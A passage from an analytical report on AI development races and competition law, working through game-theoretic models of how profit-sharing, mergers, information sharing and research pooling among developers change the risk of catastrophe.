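In the middle row, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which would be worth just under 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3, so the follower has no reason to undercut. In the top row, the follower gets nothing from the leader's success and would accept any risk to win. The leader is therefore secure only at a safety level of 0.3, where the follower has no precautions left to drop.

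The leader wins in all three rows, but in two of them it takes a large risk because of what the follower would otherwise do. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all developers have the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the follower's. So the follower's stake in the leader makes the leader careful, and a rule that stopped followers from investing in leaders would do more harm than one that stopped leaders from investing in followers.

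Fear of disaster restrains the follower here only because cutting corners would make a disaster more likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which this restraint disappears. A catastrophe would hurt each side just as much if its rival went first, so only the fear of being beaten affects its decision about whether to go first.

### Shared stakes and shared technology

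A ban on shared stakes raises *e* and therefore the risk. In the example, voiding the agreement to hand over a third of the prize raises the risk from 40 to 70 percent. A ban on giving technology to the follower can reduce the risk, because it preserves the lead, *D*. If the leader in the middle row gave away enough research to shrink its lead from 0.3 to 0.1, its safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.2, and the risk would double to 80 percent.

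Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. They treat these only as ways to lower enmity, although sharing technology would usually reduce the lead too. If a joint project halves enmity from 1 to 0.5 and shrinks the lead from 0.3 to 0.2, the risk falls from 70 to 60 percent. If it shrinks the lead to 0.1 instead, the risk rises to 80 percent. Cooperation between leader and follower makes this race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than the lead.

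On this reasoning, the law should be more tolerant of rivals that share profits than of rivals that share training methods. American competition law tends to do the opposite. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, described above, protects qualifying joint research but doesn't protect rivals that only agree to share profits.

Keeping a rival behind is not always safe either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that must decide whether to use a new technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivalry is moderate or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state holds back until it catches up. In a bitter rivalry, a larger gap between the states increases the risk. An export ban that keeps a foreign developer behind but makes its government more hostile could therefore raise the risk.

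Enmity also depends on what developers believe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that people who favour racing may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Askell and colleagues write that mistaken beliefs about how much developers' interests conflict are one obstacle to cooperation. If they are right, conversation might lower *e* without any transfer of money, and a ban on shareholdings would matter less than a ban on talking.

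### The number of developers

When developers know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second-placed developer. Additional developers increase the danger because they make a close race more likely. Armstrong and colleagues draw each capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ. With a larger μ, the outcome depends more on capability and less on skimping on safety. The average lead with *n* developers is μ/(*n* + 1). At *e* = 1 and μ = 1, the average risk is therefore 67 percent with two developers, 75 percent with three and 83 percent with five.

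However, adding developers can lower the risk when each developer knows only its own capability. Only weak developers then take large risks, and in a large field the winner is seldom weak. At an enmity of *e* = 0.5, going from two developers to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent when μ = 1, but lowers it from 3 percent to about 1 percent when μ = 5. This is a poor argument for keeping developers apart, because at this level of enmity, adding developers lowers the risk only when it is already down to about 5 percent.

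Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of competitors. But their formulas compare races with few developers to races with many, and leave out how merging changes a developer's capability. If the second and third of three developers merged and drew level with the leader, there would be fewer rivals but no lead, and the leader's safety would fall to zero in the *D*/*e* formula.

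### What developers know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these risks for two developers:

| Enmity and spread of capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
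| *e* = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is safest when developers know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A developer in that position has an even chance of winning anyway, and dropping precautions might spoil a race it would have won. Once developers know their own capabilities, the weak ones start to take more risks with safety. If they also know each other's, weak developers that are far behind can give up, but close rivals cut safety precautions to a minimum. Whether it is worse for developers to know only their own capabilities or everyone's depends on the enmity between them and on how widely capabilities vary.

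Taken literally, this would be an argument for banning developers from testing each other's unreleased models, since the tests could show them that they are nearly level. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that it holds only in some races. They model two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and drop the assumption that the higher score always wins. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

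1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the winner is a matter of luck. A state that leads by 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time at *m* = 6, and 88 percent of the time at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches *D*/*e*, so the older model is the extreme case in which the tiniest advantage settles everything.

In a worked example with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, knowing each other's capabilities makes the race safer if *m* is below 6 and more dangerous if it is above 6. When luck plays a larger part, cutting safety gives a state less of an advantage, and states that can see each other's strength soon become more careful. A state that knows it is weak but doesn't know its rival's strength keeps taking risks, because the rival might be just as weak.

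Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented that race. In the satellite race, information had the opposite effect. The launch of the first Sputnik in October 1957 showed the Americans that they had a close rival, and within four months they hurried a satellite from their own delayed programme into orbit. These cases show that the theory can describe real races, but they don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations and both races had other causes.

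Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works. Frontier developers mostly improve a known kind of model with more computing power and better training, which suggests a fairly decisive race, though an unexpected discovery could still change who leads. So the worry about revealing capabilities is worth taking seriously, at least between developers that are nearly level.

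### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues work with a wider set of payoffs than enmity alone. They name five conditions that make it more likely that a developer will be careful:

- High trust: it thinks the others will probably be careful too.
- Shared upside: it gains a lot if everyone is careful.
- Low exposure: it loses little if it is careful and a rival is not.
- Low advantage: it gains little by being hasty while a rival is careful.
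- Shared downside: it does badly if everyone is hasty.

Enmity mainly affects exposure, because it makes losing to a less careful rival worse. A shared stake can end a prisoner's dilemma. In the one described earlier, a lone hasty developer gained 4 and its careful rival gained nothing. If the hasty developer has to give 1.5 to the careful one, it keeps only 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would gain by being careful too. The careful developer gets 1.5, which is more than the 1 it would gain by being hasty as well. Each developer then does better by being careful, whatever the other does.

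Askell and colleagues link joint research to all five conditions, and openness mainly to trust, exposure and advantage. The other entries in the table follow from how each arrangement works.

| A ban on | Conditions it weakens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing profits or owning part of a rival | Low exposure, low advantage | The loser gets nothing and the winner keeps everything |
| Exchanging safety or incident information | High trust, shared downside | Developers see less of each other's precautions and of how badly things can go wrong |
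| Testing each other's models | High trust, low exposure, low advantage | A hasty developer can hide its haste for longer |
| Joint development | All five, to some degree | Partners lose common solutions, common gains and daily contact |
| Consolidation | Low exposure, low advantage | The would-be partners go on competing for the same prize |
| Handover | Low exposure | A careful leader still has to fear that the follower will overtake it |
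| Agreeing on a pace | High trust, and low advantage if the agreement had penalties | No developer can rely on a rival's promise or make it pay for breaking one |

Openness helps in this scheme because trust depends on knowing how careful a rival is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it can do harm because developers learn how capable their rivals are. An outside tester who reported whether a model had passed a safety test, but not how capable it was, would give developers more of the helpful information. A law that restricts all exchange between developers blocks both kinds of information.

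### The assumptions behind the result

The *D*/*e* formula is based on a race with a single winner. Askell and colleagues point out that being first may be worth little, since later companies can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. AI development may also be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finish line. In either case, losing would do a company less harm than the formula implies. But a continuing race would still tempt close rivals to hurry, and Askell and colleagues note that such races tend to end with one dominant company.

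Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but the Hugging Face attack showed that a developer's systems can do harm before it wins the race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues also count the loser's precautions, the race becomes more dangerous. If both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, each chooses a level of safety 45 percent lower than if only the winner's precautions counted (unless the original level was already at its maximum). This is because each state still bears the full burden of its own precautions, but they now contribute only half of the overall safety.

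Another assumption is that developers choose their level of safety only once, whereas real developers choose again with every model and can see some of what their rivals did last time. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be easier under these conditions, because rivals can learn to trust a careful developer and retaliate against a hasty one. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a future race can lead firms to hold back now, even if they own no part of each other, though this is harder when capabilities are hidden. A ban on shared stakes would then remove only one of several reasons for care. But if AI advanced so fast that the first big lead decided the race, developers would have few chances to retaliate, and the assumption of a single choice would be more accurate.

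The assumption that safety always slows developers down is the easiest to dispute. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that developers need some safety for their systems to work at all. Customers have little use for a model that ignores their instructions. Askell and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that money spent on safety speeds up development less than the same money spent elsewhere.

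Suppose, in the same example, that the first 0.4 of safety does not slow a developer down, so no developer has a reason to go below it. A leader with a lead of 0.3 can then choose a safety level of 0.7, because the follower could win only by going below 0.4, which would not make it any faster. The risk is 30 percent whether *e* is 1 or 0.5, so a stake that halves enmity does not reduce it. A law requiring a safety level of at least 0.4 would have the same effect. Shared stakes therefore matter most where neither the market nor the law sets a minimum.

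All these models also assume that developers calculate their best course and follow it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such a race by having pairs of participants repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeated the game with language models, a safe choice moved a player forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one in five chance of being the last. Every unsafe choice increased the player's risk of losing everything at the end, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent.

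The experiment did not support the expected difference between these risk levels, or a link between unsafe choices and participants' general willingness to take risks. Unsafe choices seemed to come from early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind. This fits the idea that the prospect of losing to a rival drives people to take risks. But a disaster in the game ruined only the player who caused it, and the prize stayed the same throughout. The researchers recommend reducing competitive pressure, but they did not test whether players would choose more safely if they shared in their opponent's winnings.

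## What do models predict if developers cannot merge or pool their findings?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers choose how careful to be but cannot change how capable they are. Economists have since modelled developers that also decide how much to spend on getting ahead, so they can study how merging or pooling findings would change developers' behaviour. Most of these models predict that developers race harder and run a greater risk of catastrophe when they stay separate and keep their findings private. How much greater the risk is depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

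### One budget for speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry spends more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

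*Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) describes an earlier version of its model, in which the time each firm needs depends partly on luck, and the risk of catastrophe depends on the ratio of speed to safety at whichever firm finishes first. A catastrophe hurts every firm, but if there is none, the winner takes a prize. When there are more firms, each has fewer resources and less influence over who wins, so it gains less from speed. But a firm's haste does damage only if it wins, and each firm is now less likely to win, so it has less reason to hold back. On balance, total speed and risk both rise with the number of firms.

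An example with invented numbers reproduces these results. Suppose *n* developers have equal resources, and each spends a fraction *x* on speed and the rest on safety. A developer's chance of finishing first is proportional to its *x*, and if it wins, its AGI causes a catastrophe with probability *x*. The winner gains 1 if its AGI causes no catastrophe, and every developer loses 1 if there is a catastrophe. If nobody minds waiting, each developer spends (*n* − 1)/(3*n* − 1) on speed in equilibrium and expects to gain (1 − *x*)/*n* − *x*.

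| Developers | Share spent on speed, and risk of catastrophe | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |

Four developers would all be better off if none of them built AGI. But if one dropped out, the other three would carry on with a risk of 25 percent. The one that left would still bear that risk, with no chance of the prize, so its expected loss would grow from 0.09 to 0.25. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use the term "critical market size" for the number of firms at which the expected gain turns negative. An article from their school, UChicago Harris (2026), uses this result to explain why some executives warn of catastrophe while pushing ahead.

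Greater danger makes the developers in this example more careful but does not stop them from racing. If each of three developers lost 3 instead of 1 in a catastrophe, they would spend only 14 percent on speed, but they would still race, with an expected loss of 0.14 each.

The critical market size also determines whether more resources help. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but lowers the risk of catastrophe on arrival if there are few firms and raises it if there are many. Impatience can explain the difference. Developers who expect to gain from AGI sacrifice some safety to get it sooner. With ample resources, it will come soon anyway, so they can be more careful. Developers who expect to lose from AGI would rather postpone it, but ample resources make holding back less effective.

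In one version of the example, developers' discount rate is half the rate at which one of them would finish if it spent all its resources on speed. Increasing resources fivefold then lowers the risk from 23 to 21 percent with two developers, but raises it from 26 to 27 percent with four. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

### The value of a month

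Gan models a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer has its own computing power, which doubles every six months. The developer uses 5 percent of this power for safety research, chooses a share for capability research, and serves customers with the rest. Capability advances faster as models improve, because they help with the research. Quadrupling the computing power used for capability research doubles the pace of progress.

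The danger at any moment, which Gan calls the hazard, has two sources. A model of a given capability adds danger each month it is in use, and training a stronger model adds danger with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share cuts the later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been. If *H* is the hazard added up over the takeoff period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*), so a total hazard of 1.39 gives a 75 percent probability.

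Slowing down gives developers more time to learn before they reach each level of capability, but it also exposes them to danger for longer. The value of a month is the net fall in *H* from one more month of delay. When developers use half their computing power for capability research, the extra knowledge from a month's delay lowers *H* by about 0.108, and the longer exposure raises it by about 0.026. After rounding, Gan puts the value of a month at 8.3 percent, a reduction of 0.083 in *H*.

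### The hurdle for slowing down

A developer slows down only if the value of a month exceeds a threshold that Gan calls the hurdle. For *N* developers it is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a head start improves a developer's chance of winning the commercial prize. With κ at 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. The prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain is π, which Gan sets at one half.

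Take one of three evenly matched developers that is considering a month's delay. It would lose 0.25 percent of its expected value because its profits would come later, and another 2.5 percent because it would be less likely to win the prize. In return, the industry's hazard would fall by only a third of the value of a month, since the other two developers would not slow down. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if a third of the value of a month exceeds 2.75 percent, so the full value must exceed 8.25 percent. The hurdle has three parts:

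- Discounting, *r*, contributes 0.25 percent.
- The hazard externality, (*N* − 1)*r*, contributes 0.5 percent, because each developer ignores the two thirds of the hazard that fall on its rivals.
- The contest, κ(*N* − 1)π, contributes 7.5 percent, because a developer that arrives sooner takes the prize away from the others.

A rule that set the same research share for every developer would remove the last two parts. No developer would gain or lose ground, and a month's delay would bring the full reduction in hazard. The hurdle would be 0.25 percent, about one thirty-third of its level in the race.

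### The number of developers

Gan's scenario gives these results when every developer spends 5 percent on safety:

| Arrangement | Hurdle per month | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 10.6% or 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
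| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | Not applicable | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Each additional developer raises the hurdle, because every developer then bears a smaller share of the hazard it creates and has one more rival to take the prize from. With four developers, each already spends everything except the safety share on capability research and leaves nothing for customers. Adding a fifth cannot make them go faster, so the results for four and five are the same.

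The unlimited common rule would require developers to almost stop capability research for nearly six years. If they accepted a delay of only one year, the risk would be 47 percent, not much below the 53 percent for two developers racing without an agreement. Reducing the number of developers from three to two might therefore lower the risk almost as much as a modest agreement on pace.

This comparison depends on Gan's assumption that the industry's total hazard is fixed, so that at the same pace three developers are no more dangerous than two. He also considers the case in which every developer adds the same amount of hazard. His formula then gives hurdles of 7.5 percent for two developers, 8.25 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five, so the number of developers hardly affects how hard each one races. Fewer developers would still be safer in that case, because fewer systems could cause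 a catastrophe. In Gan's calculations for one to five developers, total risk rises with their number under either assumption.

### Pooling findings

If every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, all developers work from the same knowledge and reach each level of capability together. Research then no longer improves any developer's chance of winning the prize, so the contest disappears.

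The hazard externality disappears too. If one of three developers increases its research, it brings forward the arrival date and raises the hazard for everyone. It therefore weighs the whole value of a month against its own discounting, as it would under a common rule. Gan concludes that the developers would slow to the coordinated pace of 69 months without an agreement.

By Gan's formula, each developer's expected value at that pace would be about 3.3 times what it is in the race, because all of them would be much more likely to survive. A ban on pooling could therefore greatly reduce each developer's expected value. But each developer would do even better if it received the others' findings and kept its own, so someone would have to enforce sharing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals by a forecasting group, uses the same incentive. Companies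 would have to reserve a share of their computing power for safety research and publish the code and results, with a few exceptions. A company that secretly used this share to improve capabilities would pay the full cost, but its competitors would also benefit.

Real pools would differ from Gan's ideal in three ways:

- Lags bring back the contest. A developer that publishes its findings six months late has a six-month lead, which in Gan's formula multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.6. A lag of one month multiplies them by only 1.08, so a short delay does much less harm.
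- Private research gives a developer a way to get ahead again. The pool would have to cover training methods, engineering tricks and unpublished experiments as well as finished papers, and the most useful of these are the easiest to hide.
- Foreign rivals could read anything that domestic developers publish. Gan's model leaves them out. The AI Futures Project counts it as an advantage of slowing American companies that Chinese ones would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Open publication would hand over some of those algorithms.

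Secrecy within the pool might keep findings from foreign rivals, but it would also exclude domestic newcomers. But the AI Futures Project warns that if companies must publish everything, they may keep their best code out of safety experiments, which would then reveal less about the systems that matter.

American competition law is more lenient towards joint research than towards output restrictions. A complete pool of findings might therefore be easier to defend legally than a joint pause, even though both would slow developers equally in Gan's model. A partial pool would be just as easy to defend, but it might only make its members faster.

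### One developer's restraint and the White House Accord

Gan calculates that if one of the three developers cut its capability research to the coordinated share of 0.06 percent, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk would fall from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would bring. If one developer cut its research only to 10 percent, the risk would fall to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three did so. That is a similar fraction of a smaller reduction.

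According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors are more hopeful that other firms would slow down if one credibly committed to caution. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize and the number of developers, *N*. If one developer slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each developer keeps without it, and speed up if it is less. In Gan's scenario, the prize is three times that amount. With two developers, the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three, the threshold is exactly three, so the others would not change their speed. With four, it is eight, so the others would want to speed up. Restraint by one developer therefore also works better when there are fewer developers.

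In Gan's model, the White House Accord does not lower the hurdle, because it lets each developer choose its own speed. Making its controls and audits legally binding would not change this. A promise to adopt the coordinated pace would not hold, because each signatory would gain by speeding up again.

The audits could still reduce the risk by making developers spend more on safety. If they raised every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing developers would raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, at the expense of customers, but the risk would still fall from 75 to 54 percent. If audits made safety research more productive, developers would also race faster, which would cancel between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. So a large increase in safety spending would reduce the risk about as much as going from three developers to two, even without an agreement on speed.

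The accord does not require such an increase, and Gan does not model how well the accord's audits would work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds little evidence about how well the measures work in the long run.

### Scenario inputs and the contest's share of the blame

The catastrophe figures in Gan's model are inputs, not forecasts. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent risk and the three companies "for the sake of example", and said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard AI would be to control.

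Gan also assumes that developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and chooses κ so that the model produces this result. The contest's 7.5 percent is therefore the part of the hurdle that discounting and the hazard externality do not explain. It does not come from observing how customers reward a head start. If developers believed the risk was much lower than 75 percent, they would race hard even with a weak contest.

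Gan repeats the calculation with a risk of 25 percent at full speed. The result also depends on whether he removes the contest or the hazard externality first:

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Value of a month in the race | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Share of the gap due to the contest, if he removes the contest first | 91% | 69% |
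| Share due to the contest, if he removes it second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The gap is the difference in risk between racing and following a common rule. Its two causes, the contest for the prize and the externality, multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of its hazard acts as though every private benefit from speed, including its better chance of winning the prize, were three times as large. In the 75 percent scenario, removing the contest alone lowers the risk to 12 percent, and removing the externality alone lowers it to 33 percent. The share of the gap attributed to each cause therefore depends on which is removed first.

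If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, the contest explains none of the gap. At 10 percent, the value of a month is only 0.63 percent. Three developers would race past the assumed pace even without a prize, because discounting and the externality alone give a hurdle of 0.75 percent. Two developers would face a hurdle of 0.5 percent, so they would hold back somewhat. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent, though these are not estimates for a full-speed takeoff, which should be riskier. If developers believe the risk is this low, sharing profits would help little, but the number of developers could still matter.

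Delay helps only if safety research makes progress during the extra time. Otherwise, each additional month would just prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and developers would not slow down, whether racing or bound by a common rule. Developers also spend more on capability research when the takeoff period is shorter. With κ unchanged, they spend 95 percent on it if the period would last 9 months at the standard research share, compared with 33 percent if it would last 36 months.

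The model also omits developers' revenue from customers during the takeoff period. The direction of the results is easier to believe than their size, because the models produce the same direction despite different assumptions.

### A merger that pools computing power

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume a fixed pool of resources, so a merged firm has all the resources of the firms that formed it. In Gan's model, each developer keeps its own computing power however many developers there are. Going from three developers to two therefore removes a third of the industry's computing power, which is more like one developer closing down than two merging.

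If the total pool of resources is fixed, a merger moves resources from speed to safety and lowers the risk. But a merged company might also attract new investment. AGI would then arrive sooner than without that investment, and the investment would reduce the risk only if the number of remaining firms were below the critical market size.

Gan does not work out what happens if two of three developers merge and combine their computing power, but his equations suggest that the merged company would behave like one of two developers in his table. Pace depends on the total computing power used for capability research, so a company with twice as much needs to use only half the share to arrive on the same date. Its payoff depends on that date, and having more chips does not make arriving sooner more valuable to it. It would therefore use about 5.5 percent of its computing power for capability research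 instead of 11 and give the rest to customers. The takeoff period would again be about 27.7 months.

This result depends on managers reconsidering their plans after the merger. If the merged company kept spending half its computing power on capability research, it would finish in 14.4 months instead of 18. The danger is greater where developers are already at the limit. If two of five merged, the new company could finish in about 11.5 months instead of 14.6 by spending everything but the safety share on capability research. Gan's equations may also overstate the danger of such mergers, because they make safety knowledge depend on the share of computing power spent on it, not the amount. Doubling the computing power therefore speeds up capability research without helping safety research.

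A merger also changes when products come out. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares two rivals with a pair that maximizes joint profit, as a merged company would. Each can release its technology immediately and find out afterwards whether it is safe, or test it first and release it later. A company that releases first keeps more than half the market.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that both companies' technologies are unsafe, and tests would reveal this for certain. A safe product earns 1 per period in the whole market, while an unsafe release costs 5 and leads to a withdrawal. If both companies wait, each expects 0.4. If one releases immediately and can later keep 80 percent of the market, it expects 0.44, so both waiting is not an equilibrium. The other company then does better by also releasing immediately, which leaves each with an expected 0.3,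 because it would expect only 0.16 from waiting. A merged company would wait, because it would expect 0.8 from waiting and 0.6 from releasing immediately.

Choi and colleagues also find the opposite problem. When tests reveal little and the two technologies are very similar, each company may wait for the other to release its product, to see whether it is safe. In that case a merged company would release sooner, so blocking the merger would delay a risky product. But having no rival would not be enough to make a merged company careful, because it would still ignore harm it did not have to pay for. In their model, if customers gain as much from a safe product as the company earns, the company must pay for half of all the harm from an unsafe one before its choices match society's interest.

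### Concentrated power

Gan's model counts any takeoff period that ends without a catastrophe as a success, whoever controls the resulting AI. But a single company that controlled an AI more capable than any human scientist might itself be a danger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) relays a warning that a company with a decisive advantage could turn economic dominance into political control and make possible "a world government dictatorship". *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) expects that a few winners could hold trillions of dollars and great power to make deals. It argues that the hope of taking the whole market also gives companies a reason to underreport risks, so the same incentive drives both the race and the concentration of wealth and power.

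This objection matters more when consolidation removes less risk. In Gan's scenario, reducing the number of developers from three to two raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25 to 47 percent. The concentration of power would cancel this gain only if it nearly halved the chance that a world which avoids catastrophe turns out well. In the invented example at the start of this section, the same change raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe only from 75 to 80 percent, and a reduction of one sixteenth in the chance that such a world turns out well would cancel the gain. The reason to block mergers is therefore stronger if one thinks the race is less dangerous.

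In Gan's model, a common rule or a complete pool of findings reduces the risk further while the companies stay independent. Concentration is thus a good reason to restrict consolidation, but a weaker reason to restrict all cooperation. UChicago Harris describes a publicly funded project that would put safety ahead of speed and encourage private competitors to be more careful. It would not give one company control, but it could give the government running it a great deal of power.

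### Lost diversity

Choi and colleagues point out that many AI systems are already built on a few similar models. If banks and hospitals depend on the same model, one flaw could disrupt them all at once. A merger, or a pool in which everyone adopts the same methods, could make AI systems even more alike.

Having similar technologies can also make the race worse in Choi and colleagues' model. If a company's technology is safe, its rival's probably is too, so the company expects more competition later and has a stronger reason to secure customers first. Pooling findings would make technologies more alike, so this result partly conflicts with Gan's. In Gan's model, the prize depends on reaching a level of capability first, which no company can do if all findings are pooled. In Choi and colleagues' model, companies with identical knowledge could still race, because the advantage comes from releasing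 a product first. Early products attract users, collect their data and make it harder for them to switch.

Consolidation could also weaken the customer pressure that Zuckerberg relies on. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that fierce competition will encourage safety investments that also improve the product, but not research into rare catastrophes. Consolidation could therefore make ordinary faults more common even if it made a catastrophe less likely.

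Separate developers may try different safety methods, but this variety reduces the risk of catastrophe only if they compare results before they deploy. Suppose three methods each have an independent 50 percent chance of working, and any failure is catastrophic. If three developers each deploy a system with a different method, all three methods must work, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 12.5 percent. If all three use the same method, the chance is 50 percent. If they test all three methods first and everyone then adopts one that works, it is 87.5 percent. Keeping developers separate allows all three methods to be tried, but a ban on sharing safety results would prevent developers from choosing one that works.

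## Can developers hold back without an agreement?

If developers would hold back without an agreement, a ban on agreements does little harm. They might do so out of self-interest, because a disaster would ruin the developer that caused it along with its rivals. American law lets a company slow down by itself, and in theory this can be in the company's interest if the danger is high enough and rivals see each other's progress soon enough. The evidence on how people and companies behave is limited and less encouraging than the theory.

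### A race against a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to improve their AI, from a full stop to full speed. Safety improves at a fixed rate that the firms cannot change. The safety threshold is the highest capability that is safe at a given date, and the frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, here the chance of disaster per year, may grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold. Because the hazard comes from capabilities that already exist, a firm that stops above the threshold remains in danger until safety catches up.

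In the model, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. If both advance equally, both earn more. The firms care only about profit, and the model leaves out harm to anyone else.

Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms stand:

- If they are level and below the threshold, both go at full speed until they reach it, and then advance only as fast as safety does.
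- If they are level and slightly above the threshold, both stop and wait for safety. If they are far above it, waiting would cost too much, so they race on.
- If one firm is behind, it races to catch up. The leader chooses its best reply, which may be to slow down at once, to race a little further first, or never to slow down.

No contract enforces any of this. A leader lets its rival draw level only because it expects both of them to hold back afterwards.

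### Three levels of danger

Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit at a rate of α per year, and its rival's progress at full speed lowers that profit at a rate of β. Safety advances at a fraction *g* of full speed. If both firms race instead of keeping to the threshold, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the hazard is below this figure, both firms earn more if they both race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.

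A firm whose rival always races can't affect the rival's progress, but it gains (1 − *g*)α in extra growth by racing too. When the hazard is above this second figure, a leader does better to slow down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, while pacing still is. Between the two figures, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The figures differ by (1 − *g*)β, so the more a rival's progress hurts a firm, the wider the range of hazards at which the outcome depends on expectations.

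Faster safety progress lowers both figures because it narrows the gap between how far racing and pacing would take the firms. A higher hazard favours pacing. Patience matters only if the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, because a race then becomes more dangerous over time and patient firms give those later years more weight. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI does at full speed.

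### A worked case

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples is easier to follow if one unit of time in their model stands for 20 years and the hazard is constant above the threshold. A firm advancing at full speed then raises its own profit by 10 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 5 percent. The firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year, and safety advances at half the firms' full speed. The two limits are therefore 2.5 and 5 percent a year. The hazard is 4.5 percent a year, so if the firms race, there is an even chance of a disaster within about 15 years.

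If the firms start level at the threshold, pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.025) = 8 years of current profit to each, while racing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05 + 0.045), or about 6.9 years. Both firms would therefore prefer to pace, but racing is also an equilibrium.

Now suppose that one firm is at the threshold and its rival is two years of full-speed work behind. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, the rival draws level after four years. The formulas give these values for the leader:

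| What happens | Value to the leader, in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both race from the start | 6.90 |
| The leader slows down, and the rival holds back once it has caught up | 7.40 |
| The leader slows down, but the rival keeps racing, so the leader resumes the race | 6.79 |

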